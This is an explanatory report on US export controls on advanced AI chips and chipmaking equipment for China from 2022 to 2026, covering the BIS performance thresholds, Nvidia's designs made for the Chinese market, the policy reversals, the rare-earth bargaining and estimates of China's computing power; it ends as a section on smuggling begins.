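# US chip export controls and China's AI sector, October 2022 to 2025

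## Which chips and tools did the United States restrict, and how did the rules work?

United States export controls on AI chips require US government permission to sell China the most powerful of these chips and the machines that make them. The government issued the first rules on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. The rules cover finished chips, fast memory, factory equipment, named Chinese organisations and the work of Americans abroad. Much of their history consists of officials setting a few technical limits and chip designers then building chips that fall just below them.

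### Chips, machines and the law

Training an AI model (building it from data) consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. So does inference, which is running the finished model for users. An ordinary processor is poorly suited to this. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands of such operations in parallel, which is why GPUs became the standard hardware for AI, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

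The American company Nvidia designs by far the most widely used of these chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Both have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which buys its machines from a small group of suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japanese ones such as Tokyo Electron, supply much of the other equipment.

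The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, under which an exporter needs BIS's permission to ship an item to a given destination. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses the licence. BIS also restricts sales to particular buyers through the Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that the government has specific reason to think are involved in, or at serious risk of becoming involved in, activities against US national security or foreign policy. Anyone selling them controlled goods needs a licence. A committee of government departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

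Neither instrument would do much to control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Shanghai. The United States relies on the foreign direct product rule for such chips. The rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on all three, so in practice the rule covers most advanced chips.

The official reason for the controls was military. In the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems. It also cited mass surveillance. Yet the chip controls set technical limits on commercial products and apply to every buyer in China, including civilian ones. The bureau pointed to Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks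 down the barriers between commercial research and the defence industry and makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up.

### The rule of October 2022

A chip needed a licence under the 2022 rule only if it met two conditions. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second was a combined data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second across all the chip's connections to other chips, excluding memory.

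The data rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, processors sit idle. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scored 4,992 on the performance test, 4% over the limit. The newer H100 scored more than three times the limit. Both chips also had fast links, so they needed a licence.

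Nvidia responded by selling nearly the same chips with slower links. The A800 kept the A100's score of 4,992, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the H800's link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on its counterpart, the H100. The H800 was also much slower than the H100 on 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing needs and AI mostly does not. The 64-bit cut did not affect the chip test, which counts only a chip's highest score.

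DeepSeek's engineers treated the slower link between chips as a real constraint. During training, they avoided splitting single layers of a model across several chips, because that method needs the most traffic between them. They also fitted each server with eight fast network cards to make up some of the loss. These workarounds worked, and BIS itself concluded within a year that chips its 2022 rules didn't restrict could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

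The other half of the 2022 rule dealt with China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, whether or not the item was otherwise sensitive, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. The limits appear in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022):

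- logic chips (processors) with three-dimensional transistors, at the manufacturing generation called 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed) of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for multinationals' factories in China got a case-by-case review. Exporters needed a licence to send certain machines for depositing metal layers to China, whatever the factory made.

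BIS also barred "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Support included shipping, arranging to ship or servicing equipment, even if it had no American content. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial, which made the requirement close to a ban. The rule applied to US engineers who maintained Dutch or Japanese machines, even though the machines themselves might fall outside US jurisdiction and so escape the controls on goods.

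### The rule of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave two main reasons for rewriting the chip rule. Some unrestricted chips were nearly equivalent to restricted ones. Chinese companies were also buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China.

To deal with the first problem, BIS dropped the data-rate condition, which was enough to bring the A800 and H800 under control. It renamed the performance score "total processing performance" (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing). Without a density test, buyers could get round the per-chip limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips. Google's TPUv4, for example, has a TPP of 4,400,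 under the old limit, but *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, put its density at 7.81, well over the new limit.

The Georgetown University research centre CSET suggests that lowering the TPP limit to 1,600, without a density test, would also have restricted discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards that officials did not want to control. Performance density helps separate new designs from old ones. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 but was not restricted because its density is only 2.45.

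The result was four tests for data-centre chips. A chip that meets either of the first two needs a full licence. If it meets only one of the last two, the seller must notify BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead without a licence. The table applies the tests to Nvidia's H100 and to its H20, which the company designed for China after the 2023 rule.

| Test | Needed for sale to China | H100 (TPP 15,832, density 19.45) | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
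|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Meets it | Half the limit |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Meets it | Density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification | Already needs a licence | TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification | Already needs a licence | Density too low by 0.3 |

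Nvidia's specifications for the H100 list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that number assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip zeros. The rule counts the speed on dense data, which is half as high. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) lists it as 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a total processing performance of 15,832. Dividing that by the die area of 814 square millimetres, given in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), gives a performance density of 19.45.

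The H20's figures are less official. When a prospective buyer asked for a datasheet on Nvidia's forum (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*), the reply was to try the sales team. The figures in the trade press are consistent, though. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16, and either figure gives a TPP of 2,368. On a die the size of the H100's, the density is 2.9.

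So Nvidia's chip fell below the notification band by about 1% on one measure and 9% on the other. The large die helped, because at a TPP of 2,368, any chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have reached a density of 3.2 and needed a notification. Nvidia therefore had an incentive to take a large, modern chip and disable most of its arithmetic capacity.

Nvidia did not have to disable any of the H20's memory. The chip has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory packaged beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second. Because the rules no longer included a data-rate test, Nvidia could also restore the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced on the H800. The H20 therefore had a faster link than the H800 but less computing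 power.

This trade-off suited inference. A language model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again but does little arithmetic on each byte, so memory speed limits how fast it generates text. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives a figure of about 74 operations in the time an H20 takes to fetch one byte, and about 590 for an H100. Work that needs fewer than 74 operations per byte therefore runs about as well on the H20 as on the H100, even though the H20 has only 15% of the computing speed. This includes token generation at realistic loads but not prompt processing, which needs far more operations per byte.

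That qualifies any measure of the rules' severity that rests on TPP alone. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip of 2025 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip exportable under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the best one exportable under the later limits. The second gap is real for training. For serving a chatbot it overstates the handicap by a wide margin, because the rule put no limit on the memory speed of a finished chip. (Washington did restrict the H20 in April 2025, by other means, and then let it back.)

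To limit indirect purchases, the 2023 rule also extended the chip licence requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Local buyers in most of these countries could expect approval, but not companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Those companies now needed a licence wherever in the world they bought. CSET notes that BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters in this way. By CSET's reading, an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia that ordered H100s would probably be refused, a French cloud company's subsidiary there would probably get a licence, and a Tencent subsidiary in Germany would get a case-by-case review.

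Gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres never needed a full licence under these tests, though the most powerful, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, required a notification for export to China. Chinese companies could also still rent time on restricted chips in data centres owned by non-Chinese firms. BIS wrote that it was concerned about this and asked for public comments.

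### Why the equipment rules needed the Dutch and the Japanese

An American ban on selling chipmaking tools to Chinese factories achieves little if the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can fill the orders. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September, with a grace period until the end of the year.

The United States and the Netherlands restricted slightly different sets of machines. Chinese factories did not have ASML's most advanced tools, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, so the dispute was over the older generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light. A factory can print finer features with these older machines by splitting one pattern into several and printing them in turn on the same layer, a method called multi-patterning. The machine has to put the wafer back in almost exactly the same position each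 time, so both governments used this accuracy, called "overlay", to decide which machines to restrict. The Dutch controlled machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i of 2018 and its successors. In October 2023 BIS set its limit at 2.4 nanometres, which added the older NXT:1970Ci and NXT:1980Di.

BIS applied that stricter line to a Dutch product by changing its rule on American content. Foreign goods normally come under US jurisdiction only if American parts make up more than a set share of their value. BIS lowered that share to zero for certain lithography machines, but exempted countries with equivalent controls. Goujon and Kleinhans point out that ASML gets lasers from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, which gave the American claim some basis. Washington was still asserting authority over an ally's most important exporter, and the Dutch government had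 to either match the American controls or have Washington enforce them.

Critics had a fair technical objection to setting the limit for China at 16 or 14 nanometres. TSMC mass-produced 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and 2019 using only deep ultraviolet machines, and Chinese factories already had many of these machines, so the limit was bound to be only partly effective.

AI chips are much harder to make with multi-patterning than phone chips because they are so large. Goujon and Kleinhans illustrate this with a wafer that holds about 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors. If 20 random defects spoil 20 of them, 97% are still good. The same wafer holds only 66 A100s, so the same 20 defects leave 70% good. Multi-patterning also adds steps, which create more chances for error. On this view, the equipment controls raise the cost of each Chinese AI chip and limit how many chips factories can make, which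 is a more modest aim than preventing production.

### The package of December 2024

By late 2024 the rules covered finished AI chips and the factories that might copy them, but a Chinese chip designer could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad and package it with its own processor. On 2 December 2024 BIS imposed a licence requirement on memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. Going by industry standards, Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the old HBM2 generation generally seems to remain exportable, while HBM2e and later generations are generally restricted.

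The limit applies to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, only the processor's TPP and density determine whether the export is restricted. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully buy 96 gigabytes of modern HBM inside an H20, but could not buy the same memory separately to use with a Chinese chip. The measure affected China's domestic chip industry much more than Nvidia's customers.

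The same package added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls. It also put about 140 more organisations on the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories.

### Listing companies by name

BIS also used the Entity List alongside these rules, and the effect of its actions depended on the company's business. In October 2022 it added no new AI firms but tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek and the chip designer Phytium. It applied a broader foreign direct product rule to them, so that many foreign-made goods now needed a licence too. In October 2023 it listed two designers of Chinese GPUs, Biren and Moore Threads, with their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Biren's BR100 had a TPP of 16,384, slightly above the H100's. According to the Bureau of Industry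 and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), any factory making chips for these firms needed a licence before delivering them, which put the firms' access to TSMC in doubt. The 2025 listings extended to companies that use the chips or build them into servers. BIS added Zhipu, a developer of language models, in January, and several units of the server maker Inspur in March. Both companies already faced restrictions on buying top Nvidia chips in China, but a listing added a licence requirement for everything else under US jurisdiction, including chips weak enough to pass every test in the table above. This closed off lawful purchases of the H20 for Zhipu, and for a company like Inspur, which builds servers from other firms' parts, it also put the supply of ordinary American processors at risk.

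## Why did US policy reverse in 2025, and how did Beijing respond?

US controls only got tighter between 2022 and 2024. In 2025 the government dropped a worldwide chip rule, blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 and then allowed them again, and at the end of the year permitted sales of a chip with nearly seven times the H20's computing power. The reversal was partly due to the change of president. Donald Trump's officials wanted American firms to sell chips widely and were willing to use export controls in trade talks. China's hold over rare earths gave them a strong reason to do so. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy most of what Washington offered.

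### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, in its last week in office. BIS published it on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, and then set different terms for three groups of countries:

- The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy almost without limit.
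- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), got a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau, remained shut out.

The national cap had exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it. A company from a capped country that met BIS's security standards could apply for its own allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could build abroad under a general authorisation, but had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one capped country.

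The rule also covered model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer publishes them.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected that it split the EU's single market, with 10 member states in the top group and 17 under caps. Another worry was that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thought the rule made most sense if transformative AI was three to five years away. China would have few chips to export in that time, so the United States would risk little by annoying its customers, but it could lose them over a longer period.

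On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The announcement did not change the regulation, although many accounts date the repeal from then. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only when a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. For 18 months, companies had been unsure which parts still applied. The new rule also restricts remote access to chips and keeps one important part of the old rule, the foreign direct product rule's coverage of advanced chips bound for any country.

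BIS also issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips on 13 May. It reasoned that these chips probably fell under the foreign direct product rule and that nobody had obtained the necessary licence. US rules forbid anyone to deal in an item knowing that its production or shipment broke export law, so a company that used an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D, even outside China, could face penalties. BIS first said in a press release that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US controls, but soon reworded this as a warning about risk. China's commerce ministry said the guidance undermined the tariff truce announced by the two countries in Geneva on 12 May, and threatened legal action against organisations that helped to enforce the guidance.

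### Deals with the Gulf states

Trump was in Riyadh on the day BIS dropped the diffusion rule. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, and several hundred thousand chips over five years. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, which the Emirati company G42 would build. Under the reported preliminary terms, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest mostly for American companies. One year's imports would have been ten times the diffusion rule's three-year national cap.

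David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that Gulf states would buy from Huawei if the United States refused to sell them chips. He also thought diversion would be easy to detect, because inspectors can count server racks. Democrats and some Republicans in Congress pointed to G42's past ties to Chinese companies and doubted the safeguards would work.

The licences came slowly and covered far fewer chips. Microsoft said it received permission in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the UAE, or about 19,000 H100s when converted by TPP. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. G42's allowance was about a third of its annual share under the terms reported in May.

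### The H20 and the rare earths

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 limits, with modest arithmetic capacity but fast memory. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which the published tests did not count. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Brookings links the decision to the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models had prompted Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to rush to buy H20s.

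Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge was about $4.5 billion because the company could reuse some materials.

On 4 April 2025, five days before the H20 decision, China responded to Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. It had been building up its export controls since August 2023, when it began to require licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. On 3 December 2024, the day after the US package on memory and chipmaking equipment, it banned the sale of both metals to the United States.

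These magnets go into electric motors, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. Shortages appeared within weeks, and in May Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it lacked parts. The Geneva truce was supposed to ease the shortage, but American officials complained that China was still issuing licences too slowly. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences and the United States agreed to lift the new restrictions.

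On 14 July Nvidia said the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Officials gave two explanations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had denied in June that AI chips were part of any exchange for rare earths, now called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in the Geneva and London talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the decision to rare-earth magnets, but said the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to reverse the decision. They argued that the H20 was better at inference than some chips the government still banned.

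In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the newly licensed chips, down from the 20% he had first asked for. Lawyers objected that the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports and that the 2018 export-control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government could call the payment voluntary, but the companies would get no licences without agreeing to it. Another objection was that a payment does nothing to reduce a security risk. The government had not put the deal into a regulation when Nvidia reported its results at the end of the month.

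### Beijing turns the chips away

On 31 July, two weeks after Nvidia's announcement, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches". In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop production.

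Beijing then extended its campaign beyond the H20. In September the market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law in connection with an earlier acquisition. The internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. By November the government had reportedly ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and those in early construction to remove any foreign ones.

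After the reversal, Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began. Brookings' statement that Nvidia never sold any H20s after the reversal is therefore slightly too strong.

According to Brookings, China refused chips despite being short of computing power partly because of industrial policy. For years it kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market, and merchants put up with worse service while the Chinese network UnionPay grew. Officials may now be accepting weaker AI models for a time to build up Chinese chipmakers. The H20 episode had also shown that Washington could withdraw a chip once Chinese developers came to rely on it. These motives are inferences from Beijing's behaviour, but concern about relying on US chips fits the order of events well, since China was buying H20s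 in large numbers until the United States stopped the sales.

### The October escalation and the truce

On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. The new "affiliates rule" covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries at once.

China answered on 9 October with rules that closely resembled the American ones. It added five more rare earths to its list. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, or if manufacturers used Chinese rare-earth technology. Officials would review applications case by case for materials used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, close to the limit in the US equipment rules. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

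Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The main terms on each side were:

| United States | China |
|---|---|
| Suspended the affiliates rule for one year | Suspended the October rare-earth rules for one year |
| Halved a 20% tariff imposed over fentanyl | Suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026 |
| Suspended port fees on Chinese ships for one year | Suspended its own port fees and promised easier licences for rare earths |

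The truce left the US limits on chips and chipmaking equipment in place. China also kept its April 2025 licence requirement for rare earths, so it could slow supplies again.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the sales revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, which is also faster, so BIS would normally have refused a licence. Trump said the decision would support American jobs and that the newer Blackwell chips would stay off limits. Democratic senators and some Republicans objected that the H200 was far better than anything China could make.

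BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to allow case-by-case review. The payment also changed form. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. An import duty avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least formally.

By mid-May 2026, Chinese companies had not bought any H200s, according to Brookings. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that "very few" had shipped and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

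The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The records mark the approved chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so a lack of US licences was not the obstacle.

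Beijing relaxed its position in August and let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. It required the companies to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. At the price of about $27,000 each reported around the start of the year, that would be about 90,000 chips, a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May.

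On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### A concession or a plan?

The timing of the H20 reversal and Bessent's own words suggest that it was a bargaining concession. The United States had a shortage of magnets, China could end it, and the licences came a month after the London talks. But it is unclear whether Beijing wanted this particular concession. Its commerce ministry described the approval as an American initiative, and its negotiators reportedly asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei make more Ascend chips.

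Lutnick's other explanation, keeping China dependent, accounts better for the choice of chip, because the H20 competes with Ascend, while memory sold separately would help Ascend. This motive also helps explain the H200 decision, which came when the truce was already in place. Brookings also interprets that decision as an attempt to make Chinese companies dependent on second-best chips so that they would not develop their own.

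Lutnick gave both motives, which are compatible but worked against each other in practice. Buyers come to depend on suppliers they expect to be reliable, and Washington had just shown that it would cut off H20 sales and then restore them in exchange for concessions. Lutnick's public talk of addiction gave Beijing another reason to refuse. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, argues that large H200 purchases would have slowed the adoption of Chinese chips and revived reliance on a platform that Washington might restrict again.

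Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It adds that the reversals make planning hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are part of the same supply chain.

### Congress tries to fix the limits in law

BIS can change its rules without a vote in Congress, which made these reversals easy. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had lobbied against it with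 White House support. The company argued that its sales abroad did not deprive American customers of chips.

The H200 decision strengthened the effort. By July 2026 senators planned to add three bills to the next defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported chips. China's embassy in Washington condemned the plan as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

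The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The H200 could therefore still be exported, but BIS could no longer approve those exports alone.

The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced chipmaking machines that print with deep ultraviolet light, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). Existing rules restrict only the more accurate models. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the maintenance terms, so ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

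Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December 2026. Faisal reports that this was the last approval supporters needed to add the bills to the defence bill. Neither the AI Overwatch Act nor the MATCH Act was law by 5 December, but McGuire expected Congress to pass both by the end of the year.

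## Where did China's computing power come from?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese companies had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Legally imported chips supplied about a sixth of it, smuggled chips another sixth, and Chinese-made chips a third. Chinese companies rented the rest in data centres abroad.

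To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The unit does not account for memory or software, so it measures capacity for training better than capacity for inference.

### Legal imports

Each US rule stopped future sales but left Chinese companies with the chips they already had. By ChinaTalk's count, they bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, equivalent to 62,000 H100s in computing power. Over the next year they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. These added the equivalent of another 155,000 H100s.

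The H20 was the next chip sold to China. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the ban of April 2025. They got about 1.5 million chips, but these amount to only about 220,000 H100e. Legal imports, including a small number of AMD chips, total about 463,000 H100e. This is the most reliable of the estimates because the sellers publish accounts.

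It is also the one the unit distorts most, because the H20 combines modest computing power with fast memory. By total memory speed, 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s.

### Chinese-made chips

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC used deep ultraviolet machines and multi-patterning, as TSMC had done five years earlier. The phone showed that a Chinese factory could make chips well beyond the 14-nanometre limit in the US rules, but not how many working chips SMIC could make or at what cost.

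AI chips are harder to make because they are much larger. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips that were more powerful. Many of the main parts in Huawei's chips were foreign. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip that year, found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

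Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC could not lawfully make the dies for its Ascend AI chips. Huawei got them through intermediaries. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B that matched one Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million is enough for about a million chips.

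Memory is now the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI considers this enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei Ascend chips but expects it to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascends it forecasts for 2026, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and half would use a slower type of memory. Huawei has also shrunk its dies, from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the new Ascend 950, probably to lose fewer of them to defects.

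To fix these weaknesses, the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases together. Huawei is building its own supply chain for processors, memory and packaging. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, some to use in its factories and some to copy, and has created a toolmaker called SiCarrier.

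Estimates of how many chips this effort has produced vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* called 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI later adopted the same figure as its estimate. Stockpiled TSMC dies may explain part of the difference, since an estimate of SMIC's output would exclude them. At the 910C's rating, the 600,000-chip gap is about 460,000 H100 equivalents, as much as all of China's legal imports.

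The Council calculated that even the high figure of 800,000 Huawei chips would amount to about 5% of Nvidia's computing power for the year. ChinaTalk puts all Chinese-made chips at about 904,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Huawei made 701,000 of these, and other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, made the rest. These figures are based on rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes actual speeds lower.

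### Smuggling

Until November 2026, sellers could ship AI chips to a Singaporean or Malaysian company without a US licence unless the company's parent was Chinese, so smugglers needed a buyer that looked local.

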